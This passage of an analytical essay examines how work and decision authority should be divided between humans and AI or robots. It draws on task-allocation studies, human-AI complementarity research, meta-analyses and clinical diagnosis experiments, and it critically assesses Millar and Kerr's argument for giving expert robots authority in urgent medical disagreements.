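The conflict with the Lego study is unlikely to be due to chance. If people were equally likely to favour either condition, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 1 would occur only about three times in a thousand, and the main preference in the Lego study was also statistically strong. The small samples are more of a problem for generalising the results. Most of the participants were young, they came from universities or a research institute, and no robot was threatening their jobs.

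In both studies, people preferred the condition in which the team worked faster. In the tangram study, the screen gave each partner seven pieces, so the person often had to wait for the robot. Participants who were free to choose placed 8.7 pieces on average. Taking on extra work, which Gombolay and colleagues treated as a bias, was probably an efficient choice here. But speed doesn't fully explain the preference for choosing. Of the twelve participants who preferred to choose, only three mentioned speed, while five gave reasons such as being in control or directing the robot.

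The difficulty of the planning probably matters too. In the Lego study, participants took about five minutes to divide 16 subtasks among three workers, on paper, before anyone could start. In the tangram study, they only had to reach for the next piece. The Lego participants also preferred full robot control to choosing just their own tasks, which is harder to explain this way, because choosing their own tasks is fairly close to what the tangram participants liked. But the Lego participants had to choose all of those tasks in advance, which may have made the choice feel more like a chore.

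Whether people understand the assignments may also matter. Only 31% of the tangram participants correctly identified the factors behind the assignments on the screen. In the Lego study, the researchers had explained the constraints, and everyone knew that the aim was to finish quickly. Yet the one tangram participant who preferred the assigned pieces trusted the robot because it seemed to follow a strategy, without knowing what the strategy was. Neither study varied the explanation while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell how much difference a good explanation would make.

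The most likely explanation is that people will let a robot assign the work when planning is hard and the robot does it well, but will resent losing that control when choosing is easy and the assignments seem arbitrary. A better test would vary whether people control the assignments while keeping the team's speed the same. Independent researchers should run it, because both research groups tested software they had helped to develop, and in both studies people preferred the condition that gave the software the larger role.

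Neither study shows that a robot should plan for an experienced supervisor. The Lego participants were new to the job, and Gombolay and colleagues cite research in which veteran operators sometimes planned better than optimisation software. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues that the division of work concerns everyone who commissions, designs or uses a system. In a factory, engineers might specify which tasks the robot can do safely, and software might handle a schedule with many interlocking constraints. Where either partner could do a task about equally well, Merlo and colleagues recommend letting the worker choose, which is sensible because it has little downside and most of their participants liked it.

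### Who does what, and what is right

Both experiments were about who should do each task. They did not address who should decide when the human and the robot disagree about the correct action, because a Lego model and a tangram each have a known solution. One party can have the right to assign tasks while another has the right to decide how to do them. In a pilot that Merlo and colleagues ran before the tangram study, an expert user was free to choose her own pieces, but when she put the figure's green foot in the wrong place, the robot moved it.

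A hospital could divide the two rights the other way round, with software assigning patients to doctors and doctors deciding on treatment. A nurse can be glad to let a robot draw up the rota without agreeing to follow its advice about a drug.

Whoever has the right to assign tasks can still determine what happens to a patient when the human and the machine would treat the same case differently. The man with chest pain gets the clot-dissolving drug if the scheduling software sends him to the robot, but not if it sends him to the physician. Whoever wrote the scheduling rule has in effect chosen his treatment, perhaps without knowing there was a choice.

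## When a human and a machine together do better than either alone

Before a hospital decides whether the physician or the robot has the final say when they disagree, it could consider using only one of them. Using both improves decisions only if the pair does better than its better member would alone, which researchers call complementarity. The usual test, given in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), is that the team's error must be lower than the human's and lower than the machine's.

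Showing that a machine improves human decisions doesn't establish complementarity, because the team must also do better than the machine alone. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. They averaged 75% with ordinary reference sources, 85% when a customised GPT system gave its opinion first, and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The system alone scored 90%. The gap between its score and the teams' scores could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the clinicians made the system's results worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them.

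The weaker result still matters where the law or safety rules require a human to decide. The hospital can't choose the machine alone in those cases, so the useful comparison is with an unaided clinician.

### How much a second member could add

Suppose a robot is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions and a human in 70%, and someone always knows which of them is right and follows that one. The pair would then fail only when both were wrong. The robot makes 10 errors in every 100 decisions, so the pair's accuracy depends on how many of those 10 the human also gets wrong. This error overlap can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone.

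| How the errors overlap | Robot errors the human shares | Ceiling for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot error is also a human error | 10 of 10 | 90% |
| The errors are independent | 3 of 10 | 97% |
| They never err together | 0 of 10 | 100% |

If their errors are independent, the human is as likely to be wrong when the robot is wrong as when it is right. When the robot errs in 10% of decisions and the human in 30%, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of decisions.

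The pair can't reach these ceilings without some way of knowing who is right when they disagree. If it settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, it will be right 80% of the time on average, however the errors overlap. If it always follows the robot, it will be right 90% of the time. To beat the robot, the human has to correct more errors than they introduce by overruling the robot when it is right. If the errors are independent, the human can correct at most seven in every 100 decisions, so eight mistaken overrulings would make the pair worse than the robot alone.

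The ceilings also assume that the pair chooses between the two original answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team with several options may settle on one that neither member first proposed. This is less likely to help with a yes-or-no question, because two members who are both wrong have given the same answer, and nothing prompts them to think again.

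The overlap between human and robot errors can change which robot a hospital should buy. Suppose the first robot is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the human also gets all 10 wrong. A second robot is wrong in 15 cases, but the human gets 12 of those right. The human and robot together can reach at most 90% accuracy with the first robot and 97% with the second. The hospital should buy the second if its staff are good at spotting that robot's errors, and otherwise buy the first and follow its decisions.

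### How far errors overlap in practice

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that before hospitals adopt a language model, they measure how often it and their clinicians get the same cases wrong. Clinicians would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, the model would work from the same information, and evaluators would check both against a reference standard. In the paper's invented example, a hospital does this for 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15, about twice the seven expected if their errors were independent. A second opinion can still be valuable when errors overlap this much, because if the clinician and model together always settled on the correct diagnosis when either had it, they would be right in 98.5% of cases, compared with 92.5% for the model alone.

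The audit needs many cases because shared errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a human-model pair with independent errors would clearly pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit for a language model.

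Errors are likely to overlap somewhat, mainly because some cases are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment cited by Amoei and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People's errors also overlapped in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis. Individuals working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Simulated committees of them, deciding by majority vote, were right 70.5% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given 75.6%.

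A human and a machine are more likely to make different errors if they have different information. In the chest-pain case, the physician might feel that the pulse is weaker in one arm, a sign of a torn aorta, while the robot has only the heart tracing and the patient's answers. But a language model trained mostly on medical writing may make the same errors as doctors, because it may have learned the habits of thought that mislead them.

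Contact between the human and the machine can also make their answers overlap. Amoei and colleagues report a later analysis of 58 cases from *From Tool to Teammate*. The system's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that tested the clinician and the system separately would not have seen this increase in overlap.

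### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest human-conducted review of the question. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different scores, it expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the team did better.

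| Comparison | Average result (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, when the human was the stronger member | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was the stronger member | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The gain from working together to create content rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between that gain and the loss for decisions probably isn't. Most disagreements between a physician and a robot are about decisions, where working together gave worse results on average than the stronger member alone.

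It is more surprising that the result depends on whether the human or the machine is better alone. If people averaged their own view with the machine's, the team would always land between the two and could never beat a stronger human. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

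Their best illustration comes from one group of researchers who used the same design for several tasks. In two of these, identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. On reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. If the errors had been independent, a team that always went with whichever member was right would have scored about 95% on birds and 88% on reviews. So unless the errors on reviews overlapped heavily, the reviewers had plenty of room to improve on the AI but couldn't tell when to overrule it. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the two tasks differ in other ways.

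The averages are a poor guide to how a team would do in any particular hospital, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would produce. In most of the experiments, the human and the machine also both answered the whole question. Only three experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance. On average, those teams did better than either member alone, but with so few results this could easily be luck.

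Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than their better member (−0.35). The second figure is based on 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. The loss shrinks to −0.20 when the most unusual experiments are excluded. Teams that divided the labour did better on both measures, though the researchers made many such comparisons and treat them as exploratory.

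AI agents searched for the papers, judged which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which would catch frequent mistakes but not rare ones. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues of language models in clinical medicine provides a more independent check. Amoei and colleagues report that it also found that teams did not reliably beat their better member.

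### Mixed groups of physicians and language models

A different way of combining answers has done better. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. The physicians and models never saw one another's answers.

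Software first matched different names for the same disease. It then scored the first diagnosis on each list 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and multiplied each score by a weight for the physician or model that produced the list. Each model had its own weight, based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and all physicians shared one weight. The diagnosis with the highest total across all lists came first on the group's list.

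Suppose a physician has a weight of 0.5 and ranks a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. A model has a weight of 0.6 and ranks a heart attack first and a clot in the lung second. The clot gets 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.8, the heart attack 0.6 and the pneumonia 0.25. The combined ranking puts the clot first, although the model has more weight and ranked it second.

A physician and a model combined in this way did better than either alone, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. All five models together beat 85% of the physicians, and adding a single physician to them still improved the results. Adding one of the best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

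Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, most often in first place. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they also did worse on the cases the models missed, and the errors were not independent. But when both were wrong, a physician and a model chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did, so their wrong answers reinforced each other less than their right answers did.

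This advantage depends on having many possible answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the gain holds particularly for open-ended questions. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, and with fixed weights, the member of a pair with more weight wins every disagreement. The scoring rule would therefore always follow the invented robot over the human and be right in 90% of decisions, no better than the robot alone.

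The size of the gain in a real clinic is also uncertain. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper bound. The models always gave five diagnoses, while some physicians may have given only one, which gives the models an advantage when a correct answer anywhere on the list counts.

### Why the most accurate machine may be a worse teammate

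In Zöller's groups, more accurate models generally brought larger gains. Greater accuracy may not help when a person chooses which of the machine's answers to accept. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person who either accepts the machine's recommendation or solves the problem personally, which takes time. A sensible person accepts the recommendation when the machine's confidence is high and solves the problem alone when it is low. The machine's accuracy on low-confidence cases then makes no difference, because the person doesn't use those answers.

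In an invented example, a right decision earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and solving the problem personally costs half a point but always gives the right answer. Two machines each face 100 cases:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, and right every time | 60 cases | 74 cases |
| Unsure | 40 cases (28 right) | 26 cases (13 right) |
| Accuracy alone | 88% | 87% |
| Team's score | 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80 | 74 + 26 × 0.5 = 87 |

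Machine A is more accurate, but it leaves more of the work to the person. Accepting its low-confidence answers wouldn't help, because 28 right and 12 wrong would earn 16 points instead of 20.

Bansal and colleagues trained machines for the team's score instead of for accuracy. In one artificial dataset designed to show the effect, a simple model's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points while the team's score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On the four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the score predicted from the machine's own probabilities rose in some cases and fell in others, but the points the team would actually have earned fell in all four. No people took part in the experiments. The work shows that the most accurate machine can be the wrong choice, but not how often this happens.

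There is better evidence that updating a machine can harm a team. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She keeps trusting it on these patients and makes the wrong decision for some of them.

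An online game tested the idea. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Workers could also have the answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting the advice would have earned nothing on average, so to earn money they had to learn where the program failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a version that was right 85% of the time. Their scores rose if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it made new kinds, they scored worse than workers whose program had stayed at 80%.

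Ordinary retraining can easily introduce new errors. When Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital on 5,000 cases instead of 200, it became more accurate overall but was right on only 40% of the cases the earlier version had got right. Developers can penalise new errors during training, which usually reduces accuracy only slightly if they accept that some will remain.

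Workers in the game could relearn where the program failed, but another kind of harm is more lasting. Amoei and colleagues warn of "complementarity drift", in which a model improves on average while its errors move to the cases that clinicians also get wrong. Suppose an update takes the invented robot from 90% to 94%, but the human now shares all of its remaining errors. If their errors were independent before, the ceiling has fallen from 97% to 94%. A team that had always followed the robot would gain four points, but a team that was good at catching its errors could end up worse off, and practice would not restore the old ceiling.

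### Chess, and machines that keep improving

Chess shows how a real team advantage can disappear. In the late 1990s the grandmaster Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, but chooses the move. Later "freestyle" tournaments also admitted teams. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster and promoter of computer-assisted chess, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the strongest chess computer, in a match lasting many months.

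According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human in such a team usually contributed little chess judgement and mainly decided which program to follow when two recommended different moves. For years, engines have been too strong for this to make sense. Engines that work on different principles still disagree, and choosing between them is useful again, but a program now does the choosing. This is a blogger's account rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

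A team can never beat its machine by more than the machine's error rate. If a robot is right 90% of the time, adding a human can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and if it is right 99% of the time, by at most one. The 99% robot makes 10 errors in every 1,000 decisions. A human who is right 70% of the time could correct seven of them, assuming the human's errors are independent of the robot's. But if the human also wrongly overrules the robot eight times, the team does worse than the robot alone. As the machine improves, the human has to become much more careful about when to intervene.

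Medicine is further from this point than chess, but recent results suggest the same trend. The best of Zöller's models gained least from adding a physician. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared eight physicians with five newer AI systems on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 57% of the time, while the AI systems ranged from 67% to 82%. All five systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who saw the case was wrong too. If the physicians' errors had been unrelated to the machines', we would expect at most three or four such cases among the eight. Someone who always picked the right answer when at least one of the five systems gave it would have been right in 142 cases, or 143 if they could also choose from the physicians'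 answers.

Most of the study's researchers work for a medical AI company, the cases were artificial, and only one or two physicians saw each case. The study also compares physicians with five machines at once. Of the 27 cases that the company's machine got wrong, another machine got 19 right, so a hospital that wants a second opinion might do better to buy a second machine.

People may still add something when a machine is strong. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI is already better at a decision, the human's contribution has repeatedly been negative unless somebody designed the collaboration deliberately. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on how much stock to order, is a recent exception. People who saw recommendations from both conventional optimisation software and a language model scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two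 alternatives, a person with the software or the language model with the software, scored 0.484. The gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the "human alone" already had the software's advice, so the experiment shows the value of adding a language model to an existing team of human and machine.

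## The argument that the better performer should decide

For the man with chest pain, Millar and Kerr would let the robot decide. Their argument covers urgent disagreements, in which the human has time to disagree but not to work out whose reasons are better. They regard slower disagreements, perhaps over a cancer treatment, as relatively unproblematic, because the experts can examine both sets of reasons. They also set aside obvious malfunctions, which a human may override. For the cases that remain, the argument runs as follows:

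1. Experts should act on the best available evidence about which action is likeliest to turn out well.
2. An expert robot, by definition, has a better record at the task than the average human expert.
3. In an urgent disagreement, nothing except the two records separates the two recommendations.
4. The robot should therefore have authority over the decision.
5. A human who overrides the robot and turns out to be right has had moral luck.

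The argument starts from evidence-based medicine. If good evidence shows that acetaminophen works best for a high fever, a pharmacist ought to recommend it over a less effective drug. Millar and Kerr call this the "normative pull" of evidence, and they extend it from treatments to the experts who choose them. If a robot's decisions turn out better than a physician's, letting the robot decide is the evidence-based choice.

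The comparison suits a hospital that has to put one of the two in charge of every case, but it fits a single patient less well. Under the definition of evidence-based medicine that Millar and Kerr quote, clinicians should combine research with their own expertise. A pharmacist who learns that a customer has already taken the day's maximum dose of acetaminophen will not recommend more, and nobody would accuse the pharmacist of ignoring the evidence.

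Millar and Kerr accept that a senior physician's record can count against a novice's, so they should also compare the robot with the physician in the room instead of the average one. Even if the robot performs better than that physician, the premises show only that the team should act on its recommendation. A hospital could achieve this by leaving the right to decide with physicians and telling them to follow the robot in urgent disagreements. It has reason to give the robot that right only if physicians would otherwise override it too often.

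### The four cases

Millar and Kerr sort decisions by whose recommendation would turn out well. The counts below apply their four cases to 1,000 decisions by the invented pair from earlier, a robot that is right 90% of the time and a human who is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. (Millar and Kerr use much the same figures in passing, nine out of ten for the robot and seven for the human.)

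| Who is right | Decisions | What Millar and Kerr conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 630 | Nothing turns on who has authority |
| Neither | 30 | The human is at least as much to blame as the robot |
| Only the robot | 270 | Following the robot is easy to justify, and following the human is hard |
| Only the human | 70 | Following the robot is still justified, and a successful override is luck |

When the robot is right and the physician is wrong, a physician who lets the robot decide can cite its record to a suspicious patient. A physician who overrules it needs some other reason. The obvious reason, that the evidence against the robot was clear, is weak because people on both sides of a disagreement tend to find their own evidence clear. Millar and Kerr therefore reject even a limited right to override the robot when it seems clearly wrong.

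When only the human is right, giving the robot authority harms the patient. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write on machine ethics, have suggested that people may hold robots to higher standards than human experts. Millar and Kerr expect anyone hurt by a robot's mistake to be angry, but they reply that the team could not have known the robot was wrong. Before the outcome, the 70 cases in which only the human is right look the same as the 270 in which only the robot is right.

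The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel used the phrase "moral luck" for cases in which our judgement of people depends on things beyond their control. Suppose two physicians overrule the same robot on the same weak hunch, and one patient lives while the other dies. We are inclined to praise the first physician and blame the second. Millar and Kerr would say that neither had a justification, even the one whose patient lived.

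They apply this reasoning inconsistently. They say that a human who wrongly overrules the robot would struggle to explain the decision, partly because it ended badly. But by their own reasoning, the outcome is irrelevant here too, and only what the team knew beforehand matters.

### Why the better performer wins most disagreements

If the team knows only the two records and the question is yes-or-no, Millar and Kerr are right, and they don't need to assume that errors are independent. In a yes-or-no disagreement, exactly one party is right. The robot's 900 correct decisions and the human's 700 both include the cases that both got right. The remaining correct decisions in each total were made in disagreements, so the robot is always right in 200 more disagreements than the human.

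| Errors they share | Disagreements | Robot right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (every robot error) | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 30 (independent errors) | 340 | 270 | 70 |
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The more errors the human and the robot share, the less often they disagree and the more one-sided their disagreements become. When there are more than two possible answers, they can disagree and both be wrong. The man's pain, for example, could come from a blood clot in the lung, which neither the robot nor the physician proposed. The robot is still right in 200 more disagreements than the human, but it may be right in fewer than half of all their disagreements.

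### When the human knows something the robot doesn't

So far the team has had no way to tell one disagreement from another. Now suppose the physician flags 60 of the 340 disagreements as resting on information the robot lacks, such as a pulse that is weaker in one arm. If the physician is right in 40 of the 60, overriding the robot gains 40 correct decisions and loses 20, raising the total from 900 to 920. If the physician is right in only 20, overriding the robot gains 20 and loses 40, and the total falls to 880.

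A physician who flagged disagreements at random would be right in about 12 of the 60 flagged cases, because humans are right in only 70 of the 340 disagreements. A physician who is right in 20 is therefore better than chance at choosing which cases to flag. Acting on the flags still does harm, because the physician would have to be right in more than half of them for it to help.

Millar and Kerr write that successful overrides "are always cases of moral luck". That is too strong if the physician's flags are right two times in three, because a successful override is then no luckier than any other good decision made under uncertainty. The claim does hold for the other 280 disagreements, where this physician would be right in only 30.

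Defenders of this argument could reply that physicians don't know how often their flags are right, and that every physician who overrides a robot feels sure. This is a fair point, but a hospital can count how many of the flags turn out to be right.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The totals above treat all mistakes alike. But in the emergency room, wrongly giving the clot-dissolving drug could kill the man, while wrongly withholding it is dangerous but may leave time for another treatment. If *p* is the chance that the human is right in this disagreement, the team should follow the human when

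*p* × (harm of wrongly following the robot) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of wrongly following the human).

Suppose that wrongly giving the drug is five times as harmful as wrongly withholding it. Without any flag, the human is right in 70 of 340 disagreements, so *p* is about 0.21. The left side is then about 1.0 and the right side about 0.8, so the team should withhold the drug, even though the physician is probably wrong. If wrongly giving the drug were only three times as harmful, the left side would be about 0.6, and the team should follow the robot.

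The value of *p* has to come from cases in which this particular robot recommends the drug and the human objects. A robot that already allows for the danger will recommend the drug only when a torn aorta is very unlikely, so objections to it will be right less often.

Millar and Kerr can accept all of this, since they define expertise by better results, not fewer errors. But it means that a robot's accuracy alone isn't enough to show that it should decide.

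### The broken leg

The best-known example of a person knowing more than a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. An actuarial table gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. But this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl wanted to judge a clinician's claim that a patient is an exception in the same way as the table. Somebody should count how often the clinician is right when making that claim, and ignore the clinician if the table does better. "Always the actuary will have the final word," Meehl wrote in 1954. The count of 40 or 20 out of 60 is this test applied to a robot.

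Meehl had reason to be wary of experts' exceptions. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up 21 factors for predicting whether Illinois prisoners would break the terms of their parole. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Among 1,000 men, 86% of his predictions of success were correct, against 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. His predictions of violation were correct 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The better psychiatrist on each measure came within a percentage point of him, but neither matched him on both kinds of prediction. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while his method gave a prediction for every man.

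Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. Recht reports that a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 predictions and found formulas clearly more accurate than clinicians in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly less accurate in under 6%. A 2006 review of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods in 52%, found no real difference in 38% and favoured clinicians in 10%. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, found that in hiring and university admissions, predictions of later performance were consistently and substantially less valid when people combined the information by judgement instead of by formula. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout call it a golden rule that formulas are at least as reliable as human experts at predicting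 social outcomes from the same evidence. Their examples also include a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters did.

Because the clinician and the formula worked from the same evidence, this result has limited bearing on broken legs, which are facts the table leaves out. In 1966 Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to studies in which clinicians had extra information, such as interviews, and still found no evidence in their favour. So extra information doesn't reliably make people better than a formula overall. But the physician with 60 flags follows the formula and departs from it only for a specific reason. That is different from judging every case afresh, and these comparisons don't settle how well it works.

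The broken leg is convincing because anyone can verify it and it almost certainly keeps Glotz at home. A physician's feeling that the patient "looks wrong" can't be verified by others, and it doesn't make any outcome nearly certain. A hospital could therefore allow overrides for particular findings, such as unequal pulses, but not for strong feelings.

Telling the robot about the finding would be better still, and might end the disagreement. In 1954 that was often impossible, but as Recht notes, software can now process far more of what clinicians record. The human then has an advantage only when there is no time to enter a fact or the robot can't use it. Some facts may be too rare for past cases to help, such as a broken leg when predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema.

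### Cases unlike those tested

Recht argues that formulas win these contests almost by definition. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them are having heart attacks. A rule that sees only the records does best by predicting a heart attack for everyone, which is right 70 times. A clinician who sees the same records and picks out ten patients as exceptions will, on average, be right about three of them and wrong about seven, for a total of 66 correct predictions.

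More generally, suppose that a fraction *q* of a group has some outcome, and that *S* is the agreed way of scoring a prediction *p* (here *p* is the prediction, not the human's chance of being right). The group's average score is

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0),

where 1 means that the outcome happened and 0 that it didn't. The best prediction depends only on *q* and *S*. If the score is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, for example, the best prediction is *q* itself, or 0.7 for the patients above. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of score determines the best procedure. It also shows two ways for a machine with an excellent record to be a bad guide. The rate *q* may come from the wrong patients, and the score *S* may measure the wrong thing.

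Rates change as the population changes. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk assessments may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. A robot's record also goes out of date. Even a current record can fail to show that the doctor does better with a certain type of patient, as in the earlier example of a rare emergency that the doctor recognised twice as often as the machine.

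Millar and Kerr can reply that they tie expertise to a well-defined task. A robot without a good record on this type of patient is not an expert on it, so the argument doesn't apply. But then somebody has to decide what type of patient the man is. He belongs to the groups of people with chest pain, men of his age and people with unequal pulses, and the robot may have a different record on each. Groups that resemble him more closely also contain fewer past cases.

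In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport made an extreme version of this argument. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so, because his chances depend on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar objection from critics of medical statistics by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is no use either.

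If a case is unlike anything in the robot's record, the robot loses its claim to decide, but the physician doesn't automatically gain one, because the physician may never have seen such a case either. To have the better claim, the physician needs a relevant advantage, such as experience with similar patients or the ability to examine this one.

### The wrong outcome, and whose outcome

A formula can be the best available predictor of an outcome without being the best way to decide, because the decision may have other aims too. Burgess's formula predicted whether men would break parole, but a parole board may also care whether a prisoner has served long enough for the crime. Kuncel and colleagues looked at grades and supervisors' ratings, among other outcomes, but a university may also want students who will work where teachers are scarce. Recht makes the same point about doctors and judges,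 who often take account of benefits that the scoring leaves out.

The obvious reply is to measure the right outcome. A hospital can judge its robot by how many patients are alive and well after a year instead of by how often it agrees with specialists. This works when the disagreement is about something that can be measured.

Some disagreements are about what the patient should want. In a hypothetical case, a robot recommends surgery for a singer with throat cancer because it offers the best chance of survival. Her doctor recommends radiotherapy, which offers a slightly lower chance but is more likely to save her voice. Even if the robot is right about the odds, its record of correct predictions doesn't show that she should value a few more percentage points of survival above singing.

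Millar and Kerr write of "desirable" outcomes without asking who desires them. They could repair the argument by giving the robot authority over the prediction and the patient authority over what to do about it. This would give the doctor no extra authority, because the doctor's values aren't the patient's either. The division is harder to apply in an emergency, when the patient may be unconscious and the hospital may have to rely on the patient's earlier instructions or on what most patients would choose.

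### Opacity

Millar and Kerr raise a difficulty for their own argument. Evidence leads the hospital to rely on the robot, but if the robot's workings are too complex to understand, nobody can give evidence for the particular decision it made. The hospital can cite only the robot's track record. When the robot makes a mistake, there may be no bug to fix. Programmers may be reluctant to change the code in case they cause new errors, and experts may have to train the mistake out of the robot as they would with a junior colleague.

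This is unsatisfying, but it doesn't defeat the argument. Doctors prescribed acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works, because they had good evidence that it worked. Human experts can't always explain themselves accurately either. Millar and Kerr warn that a legal duty to make robots explain themselves might prevent some of the good the robots could do.

Opacity undermines the exceptions more than the general rule. A physician who has felt unequal pulses needs to know whether the robot has already taken them into account. If it has, the physician has no special information, and the override has the usual odds of 70 in 340. The physician could learn this in seconds from a list of the findings the robot received, without a full explanation of its reasoning.

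### The worth of human judgement

Some people will still want a human to decide. Millar and Kerr mention the television doctors Gregory House and Leonard McCoy, who would trust intuition over a machine. One of the two writers admits to sympathizing deeply with this, but they concede that trusting intuition doesn't help much if the robot is right nine times in ten and the human is right seven times.

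The practical part of the worry is that experts who constantly defer to software may lose their expertise and become complacent, as Recht warns. They would then also get worse at noticing broken legs. This harm is real, but it falls on future patients, and the hospital can reduce it without letting physicians overrule the robot in emergencies. For instance, physicians could practise on past cases or commit to a diagnosis before they see the robot's.

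Another view is that people have a claim to be judged by a person, even if the person is less accurate. This is more plausible for parole than for chest pain. A prisoner may reasonably want a hearing before someone who can be moved by what he says. But a person who is free to show mercy is also free to act on prejudice. Burgess, who was arguing for a more liberal parole system, thought his formula would be fairer and less political than the people it would replace.

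Anyone who defends human authority on this ground has to accept more mistakes. If the human always decides, the pair in the invented example makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 decisions instead of 100. Some people might accept the extra mistakes for a more humane parole system, but very few would in an emergency room.

Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about its effect on them than about the average effect. That is true, but unless a patient has special information about his own case, the average for people like him is the best guide to his chances, so the man with chest pain has the same reason as the hospital to want the better performer.

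### A presumption in the robot's favour

Millar and Kerr's argument therefore supports a presumption that the team should follow the robot, although not a rule that it must always do so. The presumption holds when four conditions are met:

- The robot has a better record than the human who would otherwise decide, on recent cases like this one.
- The record measures the outcome that matters to the patient, including how much harm each kind of mistake does.
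- The disagreement is about facts or predictions, and not about what the patient should value.
- There is no time to compare reasons or consult a third expert.

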